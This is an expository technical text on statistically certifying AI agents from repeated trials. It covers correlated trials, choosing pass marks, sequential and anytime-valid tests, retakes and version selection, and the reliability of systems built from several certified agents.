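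A tester who has several complete runs of the same tasks can check for run-wide faults. If the trials within a run are otherwise independent, the variance of the run's overall pass rate should be about

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)(1-\rho)}{G}.$$

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. The score varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a spread of that size can occur without a fault that affects a whole run.

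The result is different for LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The formula gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points at a correlation of 0.5, and no more than 4.7 even if all the tasks were equally difficult. The observed figure is higher, so something probably affected many tasks in the same run. The grader is a language model that writes new marking criteria each time, but that alone would explain the excess only if its strictness shifted from run to run.

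The provider's servers can also distort the estimate. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeated runs would not be independent if the provider reused stored responses or changed its service. They couldn't check for changes over time because their own runs were processed in batches in an unknown order.

Even the same agent can look noticeably less consistent in a second test. Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had inconsistent results on 25% of their 87 tasks. They then drew 50 of those tasks and ran the same configuration on them five more times, and 23 (46%) were inconsistent. They had expected about 13, and the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

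## Designing and analysing a gate when trials are correlated

No analysis can turn 40 attempts at one task into evidence about 40 tasks. A tester who expects correlated trials therefore has to decide how to divide the budget between new tasks and repeated attempts before setting the size of the test and the pass mark.

### More tasks before more repeats

With $G$ tasks and $N$ trials in total, the variance of the measured pass rate is again $\tau^2/G + w/N$, where the first term comes from differences between tasks and the second from inconsistency within them. If $N$ is fixed, the tester can reduce the variance only by spreading the trials over more tasks, which shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

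*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* gives an example with a budget of 400 trials, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, a correlation of 0.83. Trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 tasks 40 times each. By the same formula, trying 400 tasks once each would lower it by a further 47%. Even at a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 tasks to 100 lowers the standard error by 65%. The paper recommends using every available task before repeating any.

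The number of tasks needed to compare agents depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public benchmarks to find what share of each one's tasks is needed to reach the same decisions between agents as with the full set. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided.

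### When repeats are worth having

The advice to add tasks first treats a new task as no more expensive than another attempt at an old one. For agents that is often false. A new booking task needs a realistic request, a database in the right starting state and a reliable grader, while another attempt needs only computing time. If preparing a task costs as much as running $c$ trials, the cheapest way to reach a given variance is to run about

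$$m=\sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

trials per task. With $c = 9$, this comes to three trials per task at a correlation of 0.5, and one or two at 0.8.

Public health surveys involve the same trade-off, because reaching another village costs more than visiting another household in the same one. Since the 1980s, health programmes have used Dodge and Romig's pass/fail plans, under the name lot quality assurance sampling, to find districts with poor services. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues, 2013) adapts the plans to correlated data. In the paper's example, an inspector in Rwanda checks the household registers of community health workers. An area with 25% of entries wrong should pass at most 10% of the time, and one with 5% wrong should fail at most 10% of the time.

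If entries were independent, 20 households would be enough. At a correlation of 0.1 between entries by the same worker, the inspector could check six households for each of five workers (30 in total), 15 for each of three (45), or 68 for each of two (136). If each worker adds \$500 to the cost and each household \$10, checking three workers is cheapest, at \$1,950. Checking one household for each of 20 workers would cost \$10,200.

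A certificate that covers each task separately also requires repeated trials of each task. Applying the 40-of-44 gate to each of 28 tasks takes 1,232 trials, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task passes all 28 gates about one time in seven. A claim about pass^k needs at least $k$ trials per task.

A few repeats can be useful when the claim is about the average over a fixed list of tasks. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, where the aim is to find the average of all 4,400 outcomes without doing every run. If each task's five runs all have the same outcome, one run per task gives the exact average. But the tester can't know that the average is exact, because one run per task doesn't show whether the other runs would have agreed.

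A second run on some of the tasks provides that evidence. With a budget of 1,100 runs, Cheng and colleagues ran every task once and repeated 220 of them, chosen at random. They used the number of disagreements to narrow the confidence interval. On 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave a narrower interval on average than drawing 1,100 of the planned runs at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%. Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats made the interval wider on all 16 configurations, at every budget where they tried it.

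The method did much worse on recorded agent runs in which each outcome took up to two episodes. There it gave the narrower interval in only 6 of 144 comparisons. Its guarantee covers only the planned runs of the listed tasks, so it doesn't support claims about requests customers haven't sent yet.

### Enlarging the 44-trial plan

The plan from the independent case has 44 trials and a pass mark of 40. Suppose a tester runs it as 11 tasks with four trials each, and trials of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. Under the beta-binomial model, an agent with a success rate of 0.80 then passes 15.4% of the time instead of 4.4%, and an agent with a success rate of 0.95 fails 15.1% of the time instead of 6.7%.

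The usual remedy is to multiply the number of trials by the design effect. With four trials per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the test needs 110 trials. That is 27.5 tasks, which rounds up to 28 tasks and 112 trials. The table gives test sizes for other choices.

| Trials per task | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 tasks, 44 trials | 44 tasks, 44 trials | 44 tasks, 44 trials |
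| 2 | 28 tasks, 56 trials | 33 tasks, 66 trials | 40 tasks, 80 trials |
| 4 | 20 tasks, 80 trials | 28 tasks, 112 trials | 38 tasks, 152 trials |
| 10 | 15 tasks, 150 trials | 25 tasks, 250 trials | 37 tasks, 370 trials |
| No limit | 11 tasks | 22 tasks | 36 tasks |

The last row follows a rule from Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues. The number of tasks can't fall below $\rho$ times the number of trials in the independent plan, however many times the tester repeats each task. At a correlation of 0.8, running four trials per task saves only six tasks and adds 108 trials.

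These sizes are approximate because the design effect corrects only the variance, and failures now come in groups of up to four. Rounding adds more error. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, compared the design-effect method with the beta-binomial model on a survey of six groups of ten people. At a correlation of 0.1, the two error rates were 9.2% and 15.3% under the design-effect method, and 13.1% and 11.8% under the beta-binomial model.

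### Checking the pass mark by simulation

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the 112-trial test. Keeping the original proportion of 40 in 44 gives a pass mark of 101.8, which a tester would naturally round to 102. To check this, the tester draws 28 success rates from a beta distribution, runs four simulated trials at each rate, counts the passes, and repeats the whole test many times. In Python this takes a few lines:

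```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()

def pass_rate(mu, rho, mark, tasks=28, trials=4, runs=100_000):
    k = (1 - rho) / rho
    p = rng.beta(mu * k, (1 - mu) * k, size=(runs, tasks))
    passes = rng.binomial(trials, p).sum(axis=1)
    return (passes >= mark).mean()
```

The table gives the exact beta-binomial figures, which the simulation should reproduce to within about 0.2 percentage points.

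| Pass mark, of 112 | True correlation | Agent at 0.80 passes | Agent at 0.95 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.5 | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| 101 | 0.5 | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| 101 | 0.8 | 7.3% | 10.1% |

Only a pass mark of 101 meets both the 10% limit on false fails and the 5% limit on false passes, and its error rates are very close to those of the original plan. A pass mark of 102 gives slightly too many false fails, and 100 gives too many false passes.

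The last row shows the effect of planning for a correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8. The effect is moderate here because there are 28 tasks. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues found that it is larger in designs with few groups. They raised the true correlation to 0.2 in two designs that meet the 10% limits at a correlation of 0.1. The error rates were 10.7% and 7.2% with nine workers and three households per worker, and 13.7% and 11.7% with four workers and nine households per worker, even though the second design has more households in total.

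The tester should also try populations that don't follow a beta curve. An agent that always succeeds on two-thirds of tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest has an average of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.5. It passes the 101-of-112 gate 4.4% of the time. An agent with the same average and correlation that succeeds 90% of the time on eight of every nine tasks, and never on the ninth, passes 4.0% of the time. The beta curve gave 4.2%. With 28 tasks and four trials each, the shape of the distribution hardly matters, though it made a very large difference when the whole test used a single task.

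Hund and colleagues likewise found that the choice of distribution made little difference, but that assuming the same correlation at every success rate could matter a great deal. One of their designs distinguishes 90% coverage from 95%. If coverage varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases, the correlation is 0.11 at 90% coverage and 0.21 at 95%. The survey needs 370 people if the lower correlation is used throughout, and 550 if the higher one is used.

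They advise estimating the correlation near whichever target rate is closer to one half, which for this gate means using agents with a success rate of about 80%. This was cautious for their vaccination data, where the correlation fell as coverage rose, but it may not be for agents. OpenAI's Astra model succeeded 87% of the time and had a correlation of 0.93, higher than that of most weaker agents. Simulating the inadequate and good agents with separate correlations avoids assuming either pattern.

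A simulation can also include causes of failure that different tasks share. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition*, a validation study of two standard survey designs, varied the correlation between people within each group and between people in different groups, both up to 0.25. Someone testing an agent could add an outage that makes several tasks fail in some of the simulated runs.

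### Five ways to analyse the results

The pass mark of 101 relies on the beta-binomial model, one of several ways to reach a verdict. These methods differ in their assumptions and in how few tasks they can work with. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the smallest number of tasks on which a perfect record would support a claim that the true success rate is at least 0.90, with a 5% risk of error.

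| Method | Assumptions | Control of error | Fewest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per task | Tasks drawn independently | Exact for any number of tasks | 29 |
| Bound on task averages | Tasks drawn independently | Guaranteed, but loose | 150 |
| Beta-binomial model | Also a beta curve, a known correlation, and trials independent given the task | Exact if the model is right | 14, with four trials each and a correlation of 0.5 |
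| Resampling whole tasks | Tasks drawn independently, and enough of them to resemble the population | Approximate | No minimum built in; simulations go down to 20 |
| Bayesian model | As for the beta-binomial, with priors in place of a known correlation | Correct on average over the prior | 28, with one trial each and a uniform prior |

All five treat the task as the independent unit. If many tasks come from one template, the template has to take that role.

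**One result per task.** The tester keeps one randomly chosen trial of each task and uses the ordinary binomial formula. This is valid whatever the correlation, but it discards information. With 28 tasks, the gate must require 27 passes to keep the false-pass rate below 5% for an agent whose true pass rate is 0.80. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.95 then fails 41% of the time. Using all 112 trials reduces that to 6.9%.

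Another option is to combine the trials of each task into one score. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks a system each question several times and records whether its most frequent answer is acceptable. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer is acceptable. Its sample size is the number of questions, so repeated answers can't inflate it.

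But combining the trials by majority vote changes what is being certified. If a system answers every yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right 75% of the time. A certificate for the majority answer is useful if the deployed system also takes a majority vote. A question-answering service might do that, but a booking agent can't make 11 bookings and keep the most common one.

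**A bound on task averages.** Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so the tester can use the agent's pass rate on each task without knowing how the trials within a task are related. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least

$$\bar p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2G}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the task averages. For 28 tasks the subtracted term is 0.23, so even a perfect record supports a claim of only 0.77. The number of trials per task doesn't appear in the formula, so repeats can't reduce the margin. A tighter form of the inequality lowers the minimum for a perfect record from 150 tasks to 29, the same as for one result per task.

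With a **beta-binomial model**, the tester fixes a correlation in advance and finds the pass mark as above. This method needs the fewest tasks in the table because it counts the evidence that repeats would add at that correlation. If the correlation is really 1, repeats add nothing, and a perfect record must again cover 29 tasks. Setting the correlation deliberately high is therefore safer than estimating it from a small pilot.

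If there are hundreds of tasks, the tester can compute a standard error from the spread of the task averages and use the normal approximation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of clustered standard error, which on two popular benchmarks could be more than three times as large as one that ignores the grouping of trials by task. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials per task, treating all 400 trials as independent made the standard error 2.9 times too small. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that with few tasks, even clustered standard errors give intervals that are too narrow.

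The *task-level bootstrap* replaces the normal approximation with resampling. The tester draws $G$ tasks with replacement from the $G$ tested ones, keeps all the trials of each drawn task together, and recomputes the pass rate. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the rate that 95% of the results exceed as a lower bound.

The bootstrap can be badly wrong for agents with pass rates near 1. If the agent passed every trial, every resample is also perfect and the lower bound is 1, however few tasks there were. An agent that always passes 90% of tasks and never passes the other 10% has a perfect record on a 20-task test 12% of the time, and the bootstrap would then wrongly certify a rate above 0.90. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes the bootstrap as unnecessary for large tests with simple sampling, so it has a fairly narrow role in certification.

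Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model that treats the correlation as unknown. Each task's success rate has a beta distribution with parameters $d\theta$ and $d(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true success rate and $d$ controls how much the tasks differ. The correlation is then $\rho = 1/(1+d)$. They give $\theta$ a uniform prior and $d$ an exponential prior with mean 1. To compute the posterior, they draw many pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the priors and weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed passes. This was the only method they tried on grouped questions that had the right coverage at every sample size.

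The prior happens to suit agents fairly well, because it puts 56% probability on correlations between 0.4 and 0.8, where most published estimates lie. A more cautious tester can shift it towards higher correlations.

A gate would certify the agent if, under the model, $\theta$ has at least a 95% probability of meeting the requirement. This rule does not by itself limit the false-pass rate. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage as an average over success rates drawn from a prior, so coverage could be lower at the particular rates a gate should reject. When they drew the true rates from a different prior, coverage generally stayed at least as good as with the normal approximation, which is a modest standard. The tester can estimate the false-pass rate of a particular gate by simulating it with agents just below the requirement.

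### A comparison on automatic graders

In September 2026, Gan and colleagues compared several of these methods on their certificates for automatic graders. Attempts that the grader scores below a threshold count as failures without a human check, and the certificate limits the share of these decisions that are wrong to 10% or 20%. Gan and colleagues chose the threshold that automated the most decisions out of 40 possible thresholds.

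On one collection of web tasks, the certificate that treats trials as independent exceeded its limit in 17.5% of task resamples instead of the nominal 5%. The strictly valid methods, the exact bound with one attempt per task and Hoeffding's inequality, were too conservative to certify any automatic decisions in any of the seven collections at a 10% limit. Dividing the sample size by the design effect didn't help either. The task-level bootstrap certified between 30% and 84% of decisions wherever the grader was good enough.

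In simulations with 20 to 500 tasks and correlations of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the bootstrap certificate's guarantee failed in at most 1% of cases. Gan and colleagues also set thresholds on some tasks and measured the errors on others. With a 10% limit, the highest error rate was 3.7%.

This is good evidence that the bootstrap worked for their graders, but weaker evidence that it is better than the simple certificate, which did just as well in simulations. The certificate exceeded its limit in at most 0.3% of cases, even on three populations designed to make it fail, one of which was matched to the web tasks where it had failed the resampling check. Gan and colleagues therefore limit their claim against the certificate to the one real collection.

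The resampling check also favours the bootstrap. It measures how often the error rate exceeds the limit when the tasks are resampled, and the bootstrap certifies a threshold only if this almost never happens. A threshold chosen by the bootstrap therefore passes the check automatically on the same data, so the simulations and the held-out tasks are more informative tests.

The strict methods failed partly because Gan and colleagues tested 40 thresholds and divided the permitted 5% risk by 40 to allow for this. At that level, even an agent with a perfect record needs 64 tasks under the exact bound and 335 under Hoeffding's inequality, instead of 29 and 150. Four of the seven collections had fewer than 64 tasks. A gate with one pass mark doesn't need this correction, so certifying an agent on one result per task is much more realistic than these results suggest.

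The same correction made the bootstrap safer than it would be in a gate with one pass mark. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap has no guarantee for a finite number of tasks and relies on an approximation that improves as tasks are added. In the smallest collection, with 21 attempts at seven tasks, the bootstrap certified 62% of decisions, while the simple certificate and the strict methods certified none. Gan and colleagues didn't rely on that result because all their simulations used at least 20 tasks.

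For a gate with a few dozen tasks, a pass mark from the beta-binomial model is probably the best choice if the tester assumes a high correlation and checks the error rates by simulation. The bootstrap is better for putting an interval around the score of a large benchmark. A tester who can find 44 tasks drawn independently from the population needs neither method, and can run the agent once on each task and require 40 passes.

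## Stopping early, retaking the test and combining certificates

The error rates calculated for a pass mark of 40 in 44 hold only if the tester runs one test of the planned length. In practice, the error rates change because testers like to stop once the result looks clear, developers try again after a failure, and companies build larger systems out of certified agents.

### Two boundaries instead of one pass mark

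Some early stopping leaves every error rate unchanged. In a 40-of-44 gate, an agent can no longer pass after its fifth failure, so the tester can stop there. An agent with a 0.80 success rate reaches its fifth failure after about 25 trials on average.

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced, saves more. It has no fixed length. After each trial, the tester calculates how much better the results so far fit a good agent than an inadequate one. With rates of 0.95 and 0.70, the ratio after $x$ passes and $f$ failures is

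$$L = \left(\frac{0.95}{0.70}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.30}\right)^{f}.$$

Each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.357, and each failure divides it by 6. The tester certifies the agent when the ratio reaches an upper boundary, fails it when the ratio reaches a lower one, and otherwise runs another trial. For a false-pass rate of 5% at 0.70 and a false-fail rate of 10% at 0.95, Wald's boundaries are

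$$\frac{1-0.10}{0.05} = 18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.10}{1-0.05} = 0.105.$$

Suppose an agent passes three trials, fails the fourth, passes the fifth and fails the sixth. The ratio goes from 1.36 to 1.84 and 2.50, drops to 0.42, recovers to 0.57 and drops to 0.09. That is below the lower boundary, so the agent fails after six trials. The tester can work out all the stopping points in advance:

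| Failures so far | Certify when total passes reach | Fail if the latest failure came by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 16 | no stop |
| 2 | 22 | trial 6 |
| 3 | 28 | trial 13 |
| 4 | 33 | trial 20 |

For the same two rates and error limits, the smallest fixed gate is 17 of 19. The next table compares the two designs for independent trials.

| True success rate | Certified by 17 of 19 | Certified by the sequential test | Average trials in the sequential test |
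|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.6% | 4.4% | 8.4 |
| 0.85 | 44% | 46% | 16 |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 94.7% | 13.8 |

The actual error rates are below the limits because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots the boundary. In a standard on sequential sampling for industry, ISO (2006) recommends such plans because their average sample is the smallest of all plans with similar statistical properties. Still, about 13% of tests of an agent at 0.95 go past 19 trials, so a tester with a fixed budget has to set a maximum length and recalculate the error rates for that maximum.

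### AgentAssay's third verdict

*AgentAssay*, published in March 2026, offers both a sequential test and a fixed-length test with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In the fixed-length test, the agent passes if the whole 95% Wilson interval is at or above the threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. The earlier example of 45 passes in 50 was inconclusive because its interval, from about 0.79 to 0.96, contains the threshold of 0.85.

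The guarantee on false passes has a small gap, because *AgentAssay*'s proof uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval while its software uses the Wilson approximation. The two give different verdicts on the paper's own example of a pass, 180 successes in 200 trials. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 0.85 does at least that well 2.55% of the time. The exact interval allows only 2.5%, so its verdict would be inconclusive. The difference matters little here, since the guarantee is only that false passes stay below 5%.

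Adding trials after an inconclusive verdict matters more, because the proof covers only one check at a fixed number of trials. A tester who checks after 50, 100 and 200 trials gives an agent at 0.85 three chances to pass, with probabilities of 1.4%, 2.7% and 2.5%. The chance of passing at least one check could be as high as 6.7%, and further checks would raise it.

The sequential test's headline saving of 78%, from 100 trials to 22, comes from experiments across several models and three kinds of work in which the agents passed every trial. This is the best case for a sequential test, because an agent that never fails reaches the pass boundary in the fewest trials. The shorter test also provides weaker evidence. At the 5% level, 22 clean trials rule out success rates below 0.87, while 100 rule out rates below 0.97. In the comparison with the 17-of-19 gate, where both designs met the same error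 limits, the sequential test used on average 27% fewer trials for the good agent and 56% fewer for the inadequate one.

### Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

Wald's test requires the tester to follow its stopping boundaries. With an *anytime-valid* test, the tester can check the results after every trial and stop for any reason.

The idea comes from gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on a pass before each trial, at odds that would be fair if the agent's success rate were exactly the required rate $p_0$. With $y_i = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, the gambler's money after $n$ trials is

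$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda\,(y_i-p_0)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and $1/p_0$, sets the size of the bet. If the agent's success rate is at or below $p_0$, the gambler can't expect to gain on any trial. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 then gives a chance of at most 1 in 20 that the money ever reaches 20 dollars, however long the game lasts. The tester issues the certificate when it does.

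*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that Wald's ratio is one such bet. With $p_0 = 0.70$ and $\lambda = 1.19$, a pass multiplies the money by 1.357 and a failure divides it by 6, as above. The paper also reports 8,000 simulated tests of 500 trials each, in which the agent's pass rate was exactly the required 0.80. For each of six bet sizes, the money reached 20 dollars in at most 4.7% of the tests.

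For the required rate of 0.90, a bet aimed at agents with a rate of 0.95 multiplies the money by 1.056 after a pass and halves it after a failure. An agent that never fails needs 56 trials, compared with 29 under an all-pass gate, but an agent that fails a trial can still earn the certificate. An agent at 0.95 needs about 180 trials on average, fewer than the 239 that the fixed gate requires for the same two rates, and it will eventually earn the certificate if the tester keeps going.

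### Correlation and the claim being tested

None of these calculations hold for a claim about the population if the tester repeats one task. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a British industrial standard, states that its plans assume defects occur randomly and independently. Wald's test certifies the 0.70 agent about 48% of the time, instead of 4.4%, with ten or more attempts at a single task, assuming a correlation of 0.5 and the beta curve.

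Anytime-valid tests have the same problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues correctly point out that their test doesn't require independent trials, but it does require that the chance of passing the next trial never exceeds $p_0$, whatever the earlier results. Repeating a task breaks that condition. In the two-task population from earlier, one pass raises the chance of another from 0.35 to 0.54, so a bet that was fair at 0.35 now favours the gambler. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example in which a single coin toss decides every trial. The success rate is one half, but eight passes in a row turn one dollar into more than 25, so the test issues a certificate for a rate above one half 50% of the time instead of 5%.

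Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe prove that such a certificate remains valid for the case sampled, such as one problem or one shared opening of a line of reasoning. It isn't valid for the population. If the tester mixes bets of many sizes and continues long enough, the chance of issuing a certificate is at least the share of cases in which the claim is true. That share can be large even when the claim is false on average. In one simulation, the claim was true in 37% of cases but false on average, and 32% of tests ended in a certificate, against a nominal 5%.

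Their AIME result for Claude Haiku 4.5 came from certificates of this kind, each certifying that the model gives a particular answer to one problem more than half the time. They collected 30 answers to each problem, using the first ten to choose which answer to test and the other 20 to test it. The certificates are about consistency, so a certified answer can be wrong.

They ran the same test on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The correlation was 0.435, but the model gave the chosen answer about 98% of the time. The claim was true on average and on nearly every problem, so the correlation could do little harm. On the 150 AIME problems the correlation was similar, 0.480, but the average was only 42.5%, below one half. The table shows which problems received the 36 certificates (24%).

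| Agreement among the first ten answers | Problems | Later answers that matched | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 60 | 15% | 0 |
| 40% to 50% | 37 | 33% | 1 |
| 60% to 70% | 16 | 43% | 1 |
| 80% to 90% | 11 | 87% | 8 |
| 100% | 26 | 98% | 26 |

Most of these certificates were probably correct, so the 24% is not a false-pass rate for single problems. Nearly all went to problems on which the model was very consistent, and none went to the 101 problems on which the chosen answer made up half or fewer of the later answers. The 24% isn't strictly an error rate for a claim about AIME as a whole either, because measuring one would require repeating the test many times on a population whose true average is known to be at or below one half.

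The remedy is to place one bet per problem, on the average of its answers, and let the money accumulate across problems. This test is valid for the population of problems if the problems are drawn independently, even if the answers to each problem are correlated. It never issued a certificate when Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe resampled the AIME problems, but that was an easy case because the average was well below one half. In a simulation of the hardest case, with the average exactly at one half, the test wrongly certified 3.3% of the time.

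### Retakes

A developer whose agent fails a gate will often ask for another attempt. If the agent is unchanged and each attempt uses fresh, independent trials, the chance of passing at least one of $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-P)^k,$$

where $P$ is the chance of passing one. For the 9-of-10 gate, this gives:

| True success rate | One attempt | Up to three | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.6% | 13.3% | 37.8% |
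| 0.70 | 14.9% | 38.4% | 80.2% |
| 0.80 | 37.6% | 75.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.95 | 91.4% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The good agent gains little from retakes because it usually passes the first time. The agent at 0.70 more than doubles its chance of passing with three attempts, and with five it is more likely to pass than fail.

A second test can also make a gate stricter. In double sampling, which Dodge and Romig included in their 1941 tables, the tester accepts a lot with few defects in the first sample and rejects one with many. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* explains that the tester draws a second sample only if the first result falls between those limits, and then judges both samples together. For an agent, the rule might be to certify after ten passes in ten, fail after seven or fewer, and otherwise run ten more trials and require at least 18 passes in all 20. Unlike a retake, this rule still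 counts the first ten trials. The agent at 0.70 then passes 5.3% of the time, and the agent at 0.95 passes 93.1% of the time. Both error rates are lower than for a single 9-of-10 gate, and the average test has about 14 trials.

For the same reason, a developer can safely continue an anytime-valid test but not restart it. If the developer is unhappy with the result so far and pays for more trials, the 5% limit still covers the entire test. But three separate tests, each starting again from one dollar, could certify an inadequate agent up to 14.3% of the time.

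Issuers can allow full retakes if they plan for them. With up to three attempts, each attempt needs a false-pass rate of at most about 1.7% to keep the total within 5%. Requiring an agent to pass all 12 trials in an attempt achieves this. An agent with a 0.70 success rate per trial passes at least one of three attempts 4.1% of the time. A good agent, at 0.95, fails a single attempt 46% of the time but fails all three only 9.7% of the time.

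This works only if the issuer sets the number of attempts beforehand and counts all of them. Otherwise, a developer can get around the limit by changing a line of the agent's instructions and submitting the agent as a new version. A developer who has really improved the agent deserves a new test, but the issuer can't easily tell a real improvement from a trivial change. One reasonable rule is to give each developer a fixed number of attempts per year for each type of agent, and to print the number used on the certificate.

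### Choosing among versions and reusing tasks

Developers rarely have only one version to submit. If a developer enters 20 versions in the 9-of-10 gate, each with a true success rate of 0.70, the chance that at least one passes is 96%. Testing privately and submitting only the best version doesn't help if the same results then serve as evidence. With 20 versions that each have a true success rate of 0.80, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will score ten out of ten by luck.

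The fix is to choose on one set of results and certify on another. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe did this when they chose an answer from the first ten and tested it on the next 20. A developer can compare as many versions as it likes in private, as long as the chosen one then goes through a single gate with new tasks. If the issuer tests all the versions itself, it can instead make each gate stricter. If it divides the 5% risk among 20 versions, an all-pass gate against agents at 0.70 needs 17 clean trials instead of 9. *AgentAssay* applies a slightly less strict correction of the same kind when one agent is tested on many scenarios.

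Reusing test tasks also lets a developer pass by fixing only the tasks the agent failed. For example, an agent might always succeed on 70% of requests and always fail on the rest. If its first test includes three requests it can't handle, retaking the same test without changing the agent gives the same score. But if the developer sees those three failures and fixes only them, the agent passes every retake of that test, while its success rate on other requests is still about 70%. The retake is good evidence that the agent can do the listed tasks, but almost no evidence of how it does on the whole population of requests. An issuer therefore needs a supply of unseen tasks, and should probably retire a task once a developer has seen how the agent did on it.

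Reusing old results can cause a similar problem. *AgentAssay* offers the option of starting a sequential test with evidence from an earlier version, to save trials. In the test of 0.70 against 0.95, ten successes with no failures are enough for a certificate. Carrying them over would certify the new version before it had run a single trial. *AgentAssay* restricts its guarantee to versions with nearly the same success rate, but the test is usually meant to find out whether the rate has changed.

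### Systems built from certified parts

Many systems combine several agents. One may look up flights and hand the result to another that books them, or a second agent may repeat the first one's work as a backup. Even if both parts have certificates, calculating the success rate of the whole by multiplication may give the wrong answer.

That calculation assumes that the two agents fail independently. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $C$ is the covariance between their outcomes, then

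$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + C, \qquad P(\text{both fail}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2) + C.$$

Agents that tend to fail on the same tasks have a positive $C$. Multiplication then underestimates the success rate of a chain, where both agents must succeed, so the estimate is cautious. In a system with a backup, where only one agent has to succeed, multiplication overestimates the success rate, which is dangerous.

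Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this in August 2026 with 18,000 missions, each of which passed through two agents in turn. The missions were retail and financial tasks such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code graded the results. In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B. At least one agent failed on 2,418 of these, and both agents failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of those 2,418.

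| If success requires | Multiplying predicts | Actual results |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents to succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one agent to succeed | 85.4% | 63.7% |

The first agent alone succeeded on 60.6% of the missions. Counting the second agent as a backup raises the success rate by 3 percentage points, compared with about 25 if the two agents had failed independently.

Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's job harder. The handoff can't explain all of it, though, because agents also failed together in a smaller experiment where they couldn't see one another's output. Three agents worked on each mission, and two agents with the same model both failed on about 83% of the missions where either failed.

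Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between the two agents' failures. With the same model, the odds that the second agent failed were about 780 times as high after a failure by the first as after a success. With a different model from the same company they were about 130 times as high, and with a model from another company about 110 times. The last two figures are too close to be evidence that changing the company helps. The substitute models also differed in ability, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one of each kind, so they couldn't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one.

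The 90% figure depends on the agents. Mistral Small failed almost 40% of the missions. In a further 1,901 missions, the much stronger Grok 4.5 was the first agent and Mistral Small the second. At least one agent failed on 113 of these missions, and both failed on 33 of those, or 29%. Their failures were still strongly linked, because Mistral Small failed every time Grok 4.5 did.

The certificates of the parts put limits on the success rate of the whole system, even when nothing is known about how the parts' failures overlap. If two agents each have a true success rate of 0.90, a chain of them succeeds between 80% and 90% of the time. Multiplying the success rates gives 81%, close to the worst case. If one agent is a backup for the other, the system succeeds between 90% and 100% of the time. Multiplying the failure rates gives a success rate of 99%, but the backup might add nothing. The limits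 become useless for long chains. Ten agents at 0.90 could in theory each fail on a different tenth of the tasks, so that the chain never succeeds.

If two certificates each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the issuer has to limit each certificate's risk of error to 2.5%. For an all-pass gate with a required success rate of 0.90, this means 36 trials per certificate instead of 29.

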